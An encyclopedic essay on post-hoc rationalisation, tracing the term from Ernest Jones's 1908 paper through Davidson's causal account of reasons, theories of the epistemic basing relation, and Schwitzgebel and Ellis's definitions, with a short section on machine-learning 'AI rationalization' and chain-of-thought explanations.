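# Post-hoc rationalisation: reasons that produced a decision and reasons found for it afterwards

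## What post-hoc rationalisation means and where the word comes from

A post-hoc rationalisation is a justification that someone finds after reaching a conclusion and then presents as their reason for reaching it, although it played little or no part in the decision. The idea entered psychology through psychoanalysis in 1908. Philosophers of action use "rationalise" in a different sense, and since at least 2017 some machine-learning researchers have used "rationalisation" for text that explains what a computer program did.

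Suppose a loan officer turns down an applicant. He asks her why, and she says that his income is too low.

"Why did you refuse?" can be a request for what justifies the refusal or for what caused it. Low income is a decent justification, since someone who earns little is more likely to miss repayments. As an explanation of what caused the refusal, it is true only if the low income contributed to her decision. Because she can give the same short answer in both cases, the applicant may think he knows how she decided when he knows only that the decision was defensible.

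The officer may have compared the income on the form with the monthly repayments and refused because the income was too low. Alternatively, she may have seen an address in a part of town she distrusts, thought "people from there don't pay", and decided to refuse. When the applicant asked why, she looked through the form for a reason to give him and found his income. His income is equally low in both cases and she gives the same answer word for word, but only the second answer is a post-hoc rationalisation, because she found the reason after she had decided.

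A *justification* is a consideration that supports a decision or belief, whether or not it played any part in producing it. Low income is a justification in both stories. A *motivating reason* is the consideration on which a person actually based a decision or belief. In the first story it is the income, and in the second it is the supposed unreliability of a neighbourhood. Causes include more than motivating reasons. If a quarrel at lunch had left the officer in such a foul temper that she would have refused anybody that afternoon, it would have helped cause the refusal, even though she never weighed it as a point against the applicant. Philosophers call any fact that explains why a decision occurred an *explanatory reason*, including facts like the quarrel that the person did not consider.

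The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* draws the same distinctions using a government that taxes sugary drinks. The tax will help to reduce child obesity, which is a reason in its favour and may also be why the government introduces it. But perhaps some members of the government own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks, and that is what moved them. The entry also uses the example of Othello, who kills Desdemona because he believes Iago's story that she has been unfaithful. Nothing justifies the killing. Othello is moved by the infidelity, which never took place, and the fact that he believes in it explains the killing. The entry quotes the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, who warns against concluding that there are two sorts of reasons, good ones and motivating ones. On his view, there is one notion of a reason, which we use to ask two questions. This fits the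 loan officer, since a single fact answers both questions in the first story.

A justification found after a decision is not always a rationalisation. Suppose the officer's manager reviews the file a week later, notices the low income and lets the refusal stand. The manager offers the income only as support for the refusal, without claiming that it was the officer's reason. This is an *after-the-fact justification*, and it is neither dishonest nor confused. The problem with the officer's answer in the second story is that she presents the income as what decided her. Definitions of rationalisation differ on whether she must believe this herself.

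### Jones and the psychoanalysts

Ernest Jones, a young British doctor, read a short paper, "Rationalisation in Everyday Life", to the first psychoanalytic congress at Salzburg in the spring of 1908. The encyclopedia entry *Jones, Ernest (1879-1958)* credits him with coining the term "rationalisation" there. Jones (1913) reprinted the talk in *Papers on Psycho-Analysis* but warned that he had considerably altered the papers in the collection, so the printed wording may not be quite what his audience heard.

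Jones began from the thesis of Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, that many mental processes have causes which the person does not suspect and will deny if anyone suggests them. He thought this was true of the large majority of mental processes in normal people. He then sorted cases by how people respond when asked for a cause. Some see nothing to explain. A man out for a stroll, asked why he went down one street and not another, will probably reply that he decided to. If asked why he wears a tie, he will think the question foolish, though he may humour the questioner with "to keep warm" or "to look respectable". Other people give a false explanation.

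Jones argued that people give false explanations because they think of themselves as rational, and so feel bound to have ready "a connected, logical, and continuous account" of what they do and think. In his view, nobody will admit to having deliberately done something irrational. When an act looks irrational, the person distorts the mental processes behind it and gives an explanation that sounds reasonable, keeping in mind the opinion of the people who matter most to him. Jones at first proposed calling explanations "evasions" if a person forms them mainly for himself and "rationalisations" if they are meant mainly for other people. He could find no sharp line between the two and suggested using "rationalisation" for both.

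Jones's example of an evasion is a man who grows up among Baptists. The man comes to feel that it is irrational to hold a belief merely because all his friends do, so he sets out to examine the evidence for and against it, but he is already persuaded and wants only a pretext. Once converted, he maintains that the evidence convinced him, and he takes offence if anyone says he believes because his father did. Jones wrote that a man from a Catholic family would reject the same arguments with scorn.

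The other example concerns a whole profession. For centuries doctors gave valerian for hysteria, a diagnosis no longer used in medicine, on the theory that the womb had wandered about the body and that a foul smell would drive it back. Doctors kept prescribing the drug after they gave up the theory, and teachers of neurology, who needed a reason to give their students, now explained that valerian was an "antispasmodic". Some doctors gave it as a sugar-coated salt to hide the unpleasant taste, although valerian had originally been chosen because it was unpleasant. Jones added that some authorities who knew this history merely remarked how curious it was that the ancients had discovered a valuable treatment with so absurd an explanation.

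The examples are thin evidence for so large a claim. Jones treats the Baptist's angry denial as part of the pattern, and elsewhere in the paper he says that when a person resists enquiry into the origin of a belief, one may rightly suspect a hidden origin. Under that rule, a truthful denial looks the same as a false one. The comparison with the Catholic is better evidence because it does not depend on what anybody admits. The arguments stay the same, the upbringing changes, and the verdict reverses. But Jones describes types, not actual converts, and even if he is right about them, the comparison shows only that the arguments were not enough by themselves. If upbringing works, as he says, by making one side's arguments seem more sensible, it may have led to the conversion partly through those arguments.

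The valerian story has a different difficulty. The treatment outlived the reason for it, which is fairly good evidence that the reason was not what kept it going. But if a student learns from his teacher that valerian is an antispasmodic and prescribes it on that ground, the explanation is his real reason. The same explanation can therefore be a rationalisation when the profession uses it to justify an old habit, and a true report when the student uses it to explain his own decision.

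Psychoanalysts took the term up quickly. In *To Ernest Jones on the occasion of his fiftieth birthday*, Freud (1929) said that the Salzburg paper had given the young science "a valuable concept and an indispensable term", and that its substance was still valid two decades later.

### Three uses of the word since

Outside psychoanalysis the word became mostly a term of reproach, as when someone dismisses an explanation as "just a rationalisation". The psychologist Fiery Cushman does not share this contempt, as the title of his paper *Rationalization is rational* suggests. He calls rationalisation one of the most thoroughly documented and "relentlessly maligned" human acts among psychologists, and includes under the same heading research on cognitive dissonance and on confabulation (sincere but false or ungrounded accounts of one's own past or motives). In his example, a person ordinarily believes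 that a man threatens his life, wants to live, and therefore shoots him, whereas a rationaliser shoots first and concludes from this that the man threatened his life. Jones had stressed the account a person gives of himself, but Cushman's rationaliser also forms a new belief about his victim. That belief might even be true. The everyday use of the word tends to hide this possibility, because it combines a complaint about how someone arrived at a reason with a judgement that the reason is bad.

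In the philosophy of action, "rationalisation" carries no reproach. This usage comes from Donald Davidson's 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons and Causes", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes as his first major philosophical publication and as a defence of a view about how reasons explain actions. For Davidson, to rationalise an action is to explain it by giving the agent's reason for doing it, and he held that such an explanation is also causal. Suppose the officer refused the loan because she wanted to protect the bank from losses and believed that lending to this man would risk one. Saying so rationalises her refusal in Davidson's sense but not in Jones's, because the explanation is true. The two uses are nearly opposite, so a reader who moves from a psychology journal to a philosophy journal can easily misread the word. Below, "rationalisation" has the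 sense that descends from Jones, except where Davidson's use is being discussed.

Machine-learning researchers gave the word a third use. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) introduced "AI rationalization", their term for explaining a program's behaviour as if a human had performed it. They started from roughly Jones's observation that people often lack conscious access to their reasons and make up something plausible when pressed. Other people still accept such explanations as giving some insight into a mind, and the researchers wanted a program's explanations to serve users with no technical training in the same way. They stated that the explanations need not represent how the program really decided.

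Ehsan and colleagues tested their method on *Frogger*, an arcade game in which a frog has to cross a road and a river. Twelve people thought aloud while playing, which gave the researchers 225 moves paired with remarks. They used these to write a grammar that could generate many more remarks of the same kinds, then trained a neural network, of a type built for translating between languages, to turn a game situation into a remark. The network produced the kind of remark specified by the grammar in 69 to 80 per cent of situations held back from training, depending on how crowded the map was. A baseline that always gave the most common kind was right 17 to 20 per cent of the time. The researchers also report that people found the network's explanations more satisfying than the alternatives tested, such as a robot that only announced its next move.

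The accuracy figure measures how well the remark fits the situation. The network received the position before the move, the move, and the position after it, but nothing about how the playing program had compared its options. If two programs made the same move from the same position by quite different calculations, the network would receive the same input for both and could score just as well on each.

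Later papers kept the idea but used different terms. *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), which trained on explanations people had produced, uses the word "rationale" and defines it as a post-hoc explanation in natural language, meant to sound like what a human would say in the same situation. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, a survey-like paper from 2022, puts "rationalizations" in quotation marks.

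*Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* describes the models that write such text as learning from human-written explanations and working from the system's hidden representation, the internal numbers it computes on the way to an output. These models are more closely linked to the system than the *Frogger* network was, but their explanations still may not identify what the output depended on.

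More recent work is mostly about language models. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by repeating that prediction, adding a small piece of text each time. Its *chain of thought* is the step-by-step text it writes before its final answer. The same model writes both the reasoning and the answer, whereas in the *Frogger* study one program chose the move and another wrote the explanation.

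### Three questions to keep apart

We can ask whether a stated reason is good, whether it produced the decision, and when the person found it. The answers are surprisingly independent of each other.

A bad reason can still be the one that produced a decision. If the officer refuses everyone whose surname begins with Q because she thinks the letter unlucky, and says so, she has given her real reason. In the story about the address, the low income was a good reason to refuse, but it played no part in the decision. Noticing a reason before deciding doesn't mean it affected the decision. The officer might have noticed the low income as soon as she picked up the form, thought nothing of it because she lends to people on that income every week, and then refused when she reached the address.

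A consideration that first occurred to her on Wednesday cannot have produced a refusal she made on Tuesday, but it can be why she upholds that refusal later. If the applicant appeals on Thursday and she looks at the file afresh, the income may by then be her real reason for saying no again.

With a chain of thought, it is harder to establish whether the reasons or the decision came first. The model writes its reasoning before its answer, but the answer may in effect have been fixed before the model wrote the first step.

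## Having a reason and acting or believing for that reason

The loan officer was an easy case because we were told what moved her. If we knew only that she saw the low income, knew that it counted against the loan, and refused, we couldn't tell whether she refused because of the income or because of the address. Philosophers disagree about what else must be true for the income to have been her reason. The same problem arises for belief, since someone can have excellent evidence for a conclusion but believe it on different grounds.

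### Three jobs a reason can do

Philosophers of action call a justification for acting a *normative reason*. Other considerations may outweigh it. The fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, and the fact that it will embarrass someone in the room is a reason to keep quiet. Many authors have contrasted normative reasons with a single other kind, which they called "motivating" or "explanatory" interchangeably. Alvarez (2009), in *How many kinds of reasons?*, argued that this confuses two different roles, motivating an action and explaining it.

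A motivating reason serves as a premise in the agent's reasoning, if she did any, whereas an explanatory reason need only let others understand why the action happened. In one of Alvarez's examples, Fred gives a lot of money to charity because he is generous, but he doesn't think "I am generous, so I had better give". Angie missed a party because she forgot about it, but forgetting cannot have been her motivating reason for staying away.

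Like Dancy, Alvarez does not think these are separate kinds of reason. For example, a nurse tells Jess to fast because Jess has an operation the next day. When a friend invites her to dinner, Jess mentions the same operation to explain why she isn't eating.

In Othello's case, the motivating, explanatory and normative reasons are all different. Desdemona's supposed infidelity motivates him to kill her, his belief in it explains why he does, and her innocence is the normative reason against killing her.

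When Othello deliberates, he thinks about Desdemona's supposed infidelity, not about his own belief in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this point against "psychologism", the view that motivating reasons are mental states. People do occasionally treat their own beliefs as reasons for acting, though. In an example the entry borrows from the philosopher John Hyman, a man goes to his doctor because he is convinced that the Security Services are pursuing him. His reason is the conviction itself, which he suspects is a symptom. If his reason had been the pursuit, he would presumably have gone into hiding.

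Philosophers also dispute whether something that never happened can be a reason. Some say that the false proposition Othello believes is his reason, while others say he has only an "apparent reason". The choice of label doesn't matter for rationalisation, because on either view he acted in light of the supposed infidelity and would be telling the truth if he said so.

### What psychologists mean by "the real reason"

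The psychologists Gantman, Adriaanse and colleagues (2017) consider questions such as why someone took a job or voted for a candidate. They write that in many cases "the real answers to these questions may never come to light", because people have little introspective access to the processes that led to their choices. It is unclear which of the three kinds of reason a "real answer" would give.

In *Why Did You Really Do It?*, Gascón (2021) tried to classify the reason behind people's choices in a well-known experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. Participants choosing among identical pairs of stockings favoured those on the right but attributed their choice to the knit or the sheerness. The position of the stockings was not a normative reason, since no pair was better than another. Gascón argued that it was not a motivating reason either, because nobody had considered it and the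 participants denied that it had influenced them. He concluded that it was an explanatory reason, comparable to a medicine that makes a man aggressive without his knowing it.

This seems right about the position. But Gascón also holds that the reasons people gave played no part in their choices, and the effect of position cannot establish that by itself. Suppose being on the right made a pair look better knitted, and a shopper chose it for its knit. Her belief about the knit is false, but she reports her motivating reason correctly, much as Othello would if he cited the supposed infidelity and left out Iago. If she instead reached for the right-hand pair and thought of the knit only when the experimenter asked, her answer is a rationalisation. Position has the same effect on her choice in both cases.

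Sandis (2015), in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, argues that much of the psychological literature conflates the reasons for which people act with other factors that motivate them. On his account, people often correctly report the considerations they acted on but are largely unaware of why they took those considerations to be reasons.

A shopper asked why she chose a pair of stockings may not be trying to list everything that made the difference, including their position, though psychologists could reply that she should. Keeling (2018), in *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge*, argues that people confabulate because they want to have met an obligation to explain their attitudes knowledgeably, by their motivating reasons. If so, a shopper who names the knit is not claiming to list every cause. To refute her, we have to show that the knit was not her reason, and finding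 a cause she left out is not enough to show that.

### Davidson's argument about "because"

Donald Davidson's 1963 paper, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), is about what it takes to act for one reason and not another.

1. Anyone who acts for a reason has an attitude in favour of actions of some kind, and believes that what she is doing is an action of that kind.
2. A person can have such an attitude and belief, and perform the action, without performing it for that reason.
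3. So something must distinguish the reason she acted on from a reason she merely had.
4. Causation would distinguish them, and no rival account does.
5. So the reason she acted on is a cause of her action.

Davidson called the pair of attitude and belief a "primary reason". He counted many things as attitudes, including moral views, economic prejudices and passing urges to do something the person considers worthless. He illustrated the difference between having a reason and acting on it with the sentence "He exercised and he wanted to reduce and thought exercise would do it". Every part of that could be true of a man who went to the gym only because a friend would be there. Saying that he exercised *because* he wanted to lose weight adds something, and Davidson wanted to know what it adds.

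Without the second premise, a person who cited a reason she really had could not be rationalising. Davidson asserted the premise without argument, but a case later in his paper illustrates it. He used the case to answer the objection that people know their own intentions in acting infallibly, whereas they don't know ordinary causes that way. Someone poisons Charles, wanting both to save him pain and to get him out of the way, and would rather think he acted from the kinder motive. As Davidson put it, "You may be wrong about which motive made you do it." If the poisoner acted to get Charles out of the way, he can explain the act falsely without inventing a motive, by citing his real wish to save Charles pain.

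Premise 4 is the most open to challenge. Davidson offered causation as the best candidate "failing a satisfactory alternative", so a good rival account could block the argument there. His strongest support for the premise is that cause and effect already explain things in a way we understand. If a bridge collapses and we learn of a structural defect, we don't ask what further connection makes the defect relevant.

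Davidson takes primary reasons to be mental states. This view, psychologism, is now a minority one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but his argument does not depend on it. Someone who thinks the officer's reason was the applicant's income, rather than her belief about it, can still hold that she refused for that reason only if her awareness of the income caused the refusal.

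### The reply from Anscombe and Melden

*Reasons, actions, and the will* recounts that many of Davidson's contemporaries were convinced that reasons could not be causes. His opponents included Elizabeth Anscombe, who wrote *Intention* (1957), and A. I. Melden, who wrote *Free Action*. They held that giving someone's reason shows the point of what he did, and that looking for causes is a different sort of enquiry.

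In an example of Melden's that Davidson reports, a driver raises his arm. When we learn that he is signalling a turn, we understand what he was doing, seemingly without finding an earlier event that caused his arm to rise. Anscombe held that a reason picks out a "desirability characteristic", a respect in which the action was worth doing. An example from Warren Quinn, adapted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows the appeal of this view. A man has a brute disposition to turn on radios but sees nothing good about doing so. The disposition causes him to turn on a radio, yet he doesn't seem to be acting for a reason.

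Opponents of the causal view also argued that a reason is the wrong sort of thing to be a cause. Melden claimed that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect, whereas the reason for an action is part of what makes it the action it is. Davidson answered that we often describe an event by mentioning its cause. When we say that a man was burned, we describe his injury by what caused it, but it was still caused. Others pointed out that no law connects threats with compliance in the way that laws connect ordinary causes with their effects. Davidson replied that he could be certain a rock had broken a window because he had seen it happen, even if he knew no law that predicts which blows break which windows.

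He then used Melden's example of the driver against Melden. The driver is approaching a turn, knows that he ought to signal and how to do it, and raises his arm. All this would still be true if he had raised it to wave at a friend on the pavement. He had a reason to raise his arm, but it doesn't follow that he raised it for that reason. Placing the action in a familiar setting makes it intelligible, but he would have had the same reason to signal in that setting even if he hadn't acted on it.

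A defender of Anscombe and Melden can reply that the context shows which reason the driver acted on. A driver who is signalling watches the traffic and leaves his arm out long enough for other people to see it, whereas a driver who is greeting a friend looks at the friend. These differences show what each driver is aiming at, and some philosophers hold that aiming at something does not reduce to being caused to move in a certain way. This reply works well for the driver but less well for the poisoner, who may prepare the same dose at the same hour whether he is moved by pity or by convenience, so his conduct need not show which. Davidson's readers have mostly agreed that there is still a fact about which motive he acted on. If they are right, the natural explanation seems to be that he acted on the motive that caused his action.

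The better reply is that causation does not mark the difference either. Davidson himself supplied the example.

### The climber

In a 1973 essay in the same collection, Davidson considered cases in which a person's reasons cause the outcome the person wanted, but in the wrong way, through what philosophers call *deviant causal chains*. In one example, which he took from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone he wants to kill and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man's desire to kill his victim caused the death, yet we hesitate to say that he killed him intentionally.

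Here the problem arises outside the gunman. David Armstrong had proposed that events must follow, at least roughly, the course the agent had in mind. The gunman planned to pull the trigger and kill the victim with the bullet, and the pigs were not part of that plan. Davidson was unsure whether Armstrong's requirement would work in every case, but he thought there was a worse problem inside the agent that it could not solve.

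A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen and the other man falls. His desire and belief together cause him to let go, which seems to meet every condition in Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). But he never chose to let go and did not do it intentionally.

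Davidson thought it would not help to add that the want and the belief must first cause a further want, to loosen the climber's hold, which then moves his hands. We would still have to ask how the original want produced the new one and how the new one produced the movement, and nervousness could interfere at either point. Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out the way in which attitudes must cause an action if they are to be the reasons for it.

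Davidson did not give up the causal view. In 1963 he had called causation only the "basic move", and he now held that it was necessary but could not say what else was needed. In the introduction to the collection, he admitted that this contradicted an optimistic footnote in the earlier paper, where he had looked forward to a full statement of the conditions. His critics can fairly complain that "caused in the right way" may mean no more than "caused so that he acts for that reason", which is what they wanted explained. Still, the climber example does not show that someone can act for a reason that did not cause the action, and the poisoner example suggests how hard it would be to find a case that does. The causal view remained dominant in the philosophy of action.

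The climber's case also shows that an explanation can name a real cause and still mislead. Suppose he tells the inquest, "I let go because I wanted to be rid of the weight." His want did cause the fall, so the statement is correct about the cause, but anyone in the room would take it as a confession that he let go on purpose, which he did not. Unlike the loan officer in the address story, who cites a consideration that played no part in her decision, the climber cites one that played a large part in what happened, though it was never his reason for doing anything. To find out whether someone has given her real reason, then, we need to know both whether the thing she names contributed and how.

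### Two jurors with the same evidence

The problem is in one way simpler for beliefs, because no action is involved. Two jurors sit through the same trial. The evidence against the defendant is strong, and both jurors understand it. One concludes from the evidence that he is guilty. The other made up her mind when the defendant walked in, because she thought he had the face of a criminal. He is guilty, so both jurors have a true belief, and they have the same good evidence for it.

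Philosophers who study knowledge say that both jurors have *propositional justification*, meaning that each has what she needs to be justified in believing that he is guilty. Only the juror who went by the evidence has *doxastic justification* ("doxastic" means "to do with belief"), which a belief has when someone holds it in the right way. Silva and Oliveira point out in *Propositional Justification and Doxastic Justification* that a person can have propositional justification without holding the belief. An example would be a juror who followed the evidence but could not bring herself to decide.

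*Propositional and Doxastic Justification* sets out the orthodox definition, on which a belief is doxastically justified if and only if the person has propositional justification for it and holds it on the basis of whatever provides that justification. The juror who went by the face fails to meet the second requirement. That requirement concerns the link between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it, which is called the *basing relation*.

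The reason for which someone acts or believes something need not be a good one. *Epistemic Reasons II* contrasts Bobby, who thinks he will meet an old friend again because a fortune cookie told him so, with Jessie, who has some groundless beliefs caused by a brain lesion. The cookie's message is a very bad reason, but it is Bobby's reason for his belief, whereas the lesion only explains why Jessie has hers. Alvarez drew the same distinction for action, between motivating and explanatory reasons. The juror who relied on the man's face is like Bobby, since she took his looks as a sign of guilt and based her decision on them.

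John Turri has argued that the orthodox definition of justified believing is too weak. A juror might have good evidence of guilt and base her belief on it, but only because she read in her tea leaves that evidence of this sort points to guilt. Her belief still doesn't seem justified, even though it meets the definition. Turri proposes explaining propositional justification in terms of justified believing, rather than the other way round. On either approach, we need to know what it is to base a belief on a reason.

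### Causal and doxastic theories of basing

The causal theory, the clearest successor to Davidson's account, holds that a belief is based on a reason only if the reason causes the belief in an appropriate way. *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that causing a belief can include sustaining it as well as creating it, as a rope keeps a hanging plant at its height. A reason someone finds later can therefore become the basis of a belief she already holds.

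Deviant causal chains are a problem here too. In Alvin Plantinga's example, you suddenly see Sylvia and believe that you see her. This rattles you so much that you drop your tea and scald your leg, and you come to believe that your leg hurts. The first belief helped cause the second, but nobody would call it your evidence for it.

Causal theorists have proposed more repairs for belief than Davidson did for action. Kevin McCain counts only direct causes. Your belief about your leg comes directly from the pain, so it is based on the pain alone. But if Sally infers one thing from her premises and a further thing from that, McCain has to say that her final belief depends on the original premises without being based on them. Ru Ye requires instead that the reason cause the belief because the person takes it to support the belief. You don't take the sight of Sylvia to support anything about your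 leg, so your belief isn't based on it. Ye's requirement may also help explain the case of the climber, whose want loosened his hands without his treating it as a point in favour of letting go.

According to doxastic theories, if you believe something and believe that a certain reason is a good reason for it, your belief is based on that reason, even if the reason didn't cause it. This simple version gets some cases wrong. Suppose a student measures a pendulum's length and uses it to calculate how long each swing takes. She knows that either quantity can be worked out from the other, so she regards each belief as evidence for the other. The theory then implies that each belief is based on the other, when only her belief about the swing time is. Joseph Tolliver added a condition to secure the right direction. Roughly, coming to accept the reason must raise her confidence that the belief is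 likely to be true. Measuring the length raises her confidence about the swing time, but calculating the time doesn't raise her confidence about the length, because she needed the length to calculate it.

A harder case for the doxastic theorist is Ezekiel, a cult member who believes whatever his leader tells him. When the leader tells him that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes, Ezekiel accepts this too. If thinking a reason good were sufficient for believing something for that reason, all his other beliefs, including those about the weather and the price of bread, would immediately be based on his belief in God. The theory also leaves out some people, such as young children. A young child can surely believe that the dog is outside because she heard it bark, without having any opinion about what counts as evidence.

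### Lehrer's lawyer

In 1971 Keith Lehrer published a case intended to show that causal theories are mistaken. Someone has committed eight murders. All the available evidence indicates that a lawyer's client committed seven of them, and everyone believes he committed the eighth too. The lawyer has absolute faith in fortune-telling cards, and he believes his client is innocent of the eighth murder because the cards indicate it. He then goes back over the evidence, finds a very complicated line of reasoning which shows that his client is innocent of that murder, and sees that the reasoning is correct.

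The reasoning does not cause his belief, however. The crimes are so horrible that the lawyer, like everyone else, badly wants the killer of all eight victims to have been found, and a complicated argument cannot overcome that wish. Only his faith in the cards is strong enough. Lehrer nevertheless thought the reasoning could give the lawyer knowledge that his client is innocent. If it does, his belief is justified and must rest on a good reason. The cards are not a good reason, so the belief would have to rest on the reasoning. Since the reasoning did not cause the belief, the causal theory would be false.

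A doxastic theorist can accept this result, since the lawyer recognises the reasoning as a good reason for what he believes. Causal theorists have mostly resisted it. Alvin Goldman replied that when he clearly imagines the lawyer believing solely because of the cards, it seems wrong to say that the lawyer knows his client is innocent, or even that his belief is justified. Marshall Swain tried to accommodate both views by allowing that someone can believe for a reason that did not actually cause the belief, if it would have done so in suitable circumstances.

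Goldman's position seems stronger than Lehrer's. Lehrer stipulates that, without the cards, the lawyer could understand every step of the argument and still believe, like everyone else, that his client was guilty. It is odd to say that he believes in the man's innocence because of an argument that could not have persuaded him of it. Lehrer's verdict is attractive partly because the lawyer could prove his client's innocence in court, and a jury that followed the proof would come to know it, but this shows only how good the reasoning is. It also counts in Lehrer's favour that the obstacle is a wish and not a doubt about the argument, and we might hesitate to deny someone knowledge merely because his feelings are slow to follow his judgement. That is a reason to think well of his judgement about the argument, but he is still relying on the cards.

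If the lawyer says "Here is the proof that he is innocent", he offers a perfect after-the-fact justification. If he says "I believe he is innocent because of this proof", his statement is false on a causal theory and true on a doxastic one.

### What follows for someone who rationalises

The juror who judged the defendant by his face is a more ordinary example of rationalisation than the lawyer. In the jury room she goes through the evidence, sees that it is strong, and says that it is why she thinks he is guilty.

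On the causal theory, she is wrong, however sincere she is and however good the evidence. Her belief is based on his face, so it remains unjustified even though she has enough evidence to justify it. If the evidence later comes to sustain her belief, "I believe it because of the evidence" becomes true, but "The evidence is what convinced me" is still false, because it describes how she came to believe it.

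On the doxastic theory, she needs only to judge that the evidence is a good reason to think him guilty. Her belief is then based on the evidence, and her statement about her present reason is true. She is mistaken only if she also says that the evidence originally convinced her. Someone who cites a reason she privately thinks worthless does not base her belief on it, but a sincere rationaliser gains the basis she was missing by finding a reason she thinks good. This is a serious objection to the theory. We introduced the basing relation to explain why one juror was in a worse position than the other, and on the doxastic theory that difference disappears as soon as the juror in the worse position appreciates the evidence she has already heard.

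Keith Korcz combines the two theories by allowing either an appropriate cause or a judgement that the reason is good, provided that the judgement arises from both the reason and the belief it supports. This deals with the case of Ezekiel, who got his judgement from his leader, but not obviously with that of the juror, who has looked at the evidence and can see how it bears on her belief. Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, describes another kind of account, which appeals to what people would say if asked to give reasons for their beliefs. If that alone determined what a belief is based on, people could hardly ever be wrong when they sincerely reported their present reasons.

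Causal theories allow for a great deal of error about which reasons a belief rests on. Jonathan Schaffer imagined a "debasing demon" that leaves a person's beliefs true and her reasons adequate, but changes which reasons her beliefs rest on. The demon can also mislead her about which reasons those are. A juror in its power could go through the evidence carefully, rightly find it overwhelming, and still base her belief in the defendant's guilt on his face.

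## What makes a justification a rationalisation

The juror who judged the defendant by his face tells the other jurors that the evidence convinced her. Her explanation is false on both the causal and the doxastic theory of basing, but that alone does not make it a rationalisation. A juror who was lying, or who had confused this trial with an earlier one, could give the same false explanation. A definition of rationalisation has to distinguish her from both of them. Some writers look for the difference in what caused her belief, and others in how she searched for reasons to support it.

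### The gap between the stated reason and the real one

On the broadest definitions, someone rationalises whenever the justification they offer for an action or attitude is not what really explains it. Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, accept this as a rough characterisation and cite several philosophers for it, including Audi (1985), in *Rationalization and rationality*. On Audi's account, roughly, a rationaliser purports to explain what she did by giving a reason that makes it look rational but does not explain why she did it.

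A justification can misstate why a decision was made even if the reason it gives was not found afterwards. If a loan officer noticed an applicant's low income before she reached the address, but refused the loan because of the address, citing the income misleads the applicant as much as if she had looked for that reason after refusing. The stated reason also differs from the actual one if she is lying or has mixed up two files, so this difference seems necessary for rationalisation but not sufficient.

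Schwitzgebel (2015) proposed four conditions for rationalisation in *A theory of rationalization*, a blog post written while he and Ellis were working on their paper. The person believes something. She tries to justify the belief, to make it appear rational to herself or to others. In doing so, she comes to accept some justification as her rational grounds. The causes of her belief are "very different" from those grounds.

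Ellis had doubts about the last condition, and Schwitzgebel admitted that it was slippery. But he had reasons for not requiring instead that the stated grounds play no part in causing the belief. Once someone has found an excuse, it usually helps sustain the belief, and she might have given the belief up if she had found nothing even vaguely plausible. Small errors also shouldn't count as rationalisation. Someone may say she believes a piece of news because Isaura told her yesterday, when it was Isaura's husband Jeffrey who did. Her belief rests on her memory that somebody trustworthy said it, so her explanation is close enough.

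One of his examples is Philip, a nineteenth-century slave-owner who becomes a professor of philosophy. Philip hears many arguments against owning slaves and always has an answer. His answers grow more sophisticated as his education proceeds, and only his commitment to the view that slavery is permissible stays the same. Each answer may help sustain that view while he relies on it, but none explains why he has held the view all along.

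### The newspaper seller's mistake

Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016) put more weight on what goes wrong in the search for reasons. In their example, Dana buys a newspaper, and the seller accidentally gives her a $20 bill in change instead of a $1 bill. She notices straight away and thinks that a man who can't give correct change shouldn't be selling newspapers. As she walks off with the money, she recalls that he sold her a wet paper a couple of times last week, and tells herself that almost everyone keeps the wrong change when the mistake is in their favour. If she had seen somebody else receive the $20, she would have thought it plainly wrong for them to keep it.

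Dana's wish to have the money is no evidence that she may keep it, but it makes her favour that conclusion and be satisfied with poor arguments for it. Schwitzgebel and Ellis say that a person rationalises when some factor with little or no bearing on the truth leads her to favour a conclusion and then biases her search for justifications, and the justifications she settles on don't mention that factor. She must also accept them, at least weakly and for the time being. To diagnose particular cases, they suggest asking what she would have thought without those justifications, or without the preference.

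On this definition, there is nothing wrong with favouring a conclusion before looking for support. Suppose you read a claim by the Ice Cream Manufacturers' Advocacy Group that eating large amounts of ice cream adds three years to your life. You assume the study is bad, look for the flaw, and decide on fairly slight evidence that the researchers must have put healthier people in the ice-cream group. You had your conclusion before your argument, but you had good reason to be suspicious of the source. Schwitzgebel and Ellis also allow for degrees of rationalisation. Miguel would be slightly inclined to accept a claim on its merits, but because he likes it, he accepts it with moderate confidence. They hesitate to call that full rationalisation and see no sharp line between him and Dana.

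The juror can count as rationalising under one definition but not the other. Suppose that after settling on guilt because of the man's face, she goes through the evidence scrupulously and finds it overwhelming, as any fair-minded person would. Because her search is unbiased, she isn't rationalising under the 2016 definition, but she is under the 2015 definition unless the evidence has replaced his face as the basis for her belief. Schwitzgebel and Ellis are mainly interested in whether people reason well, and by that standard her review of the evidence is faultless. But "The evidence is what convinced me" is still false, and it would mislead a defence lawyer who wanted to know how she reached her verdict.

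### Before or after the act

In *Rationalization is rational*, Cushman defines rationalisation as performing an action and then concocting the beliefs and desires that would have made it rational. For example, a man who has eaten the last cookie says he did it so that nobody else would feel awkward about taking it. Cushman most wants to explain why people often go on to adopt the beliefs and desires they have concocted.

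In one of the replies printed with the paper, Ellis and Schwitzgebel objected that Cushman had described only one form of rationalisation, and not the most typical one. People rationalise opinions as well as actions, as Jones said in 1908. They also rationalise actions they have not yet taken. Dana finds her excuses before she walks away with the $20, and she might have given the money back if she hadn't found a passable one. Ellis and Schwitzgebel accept that Cushman could treat cases like hers as derived from a more basic form, but they think he would have to argue for it.

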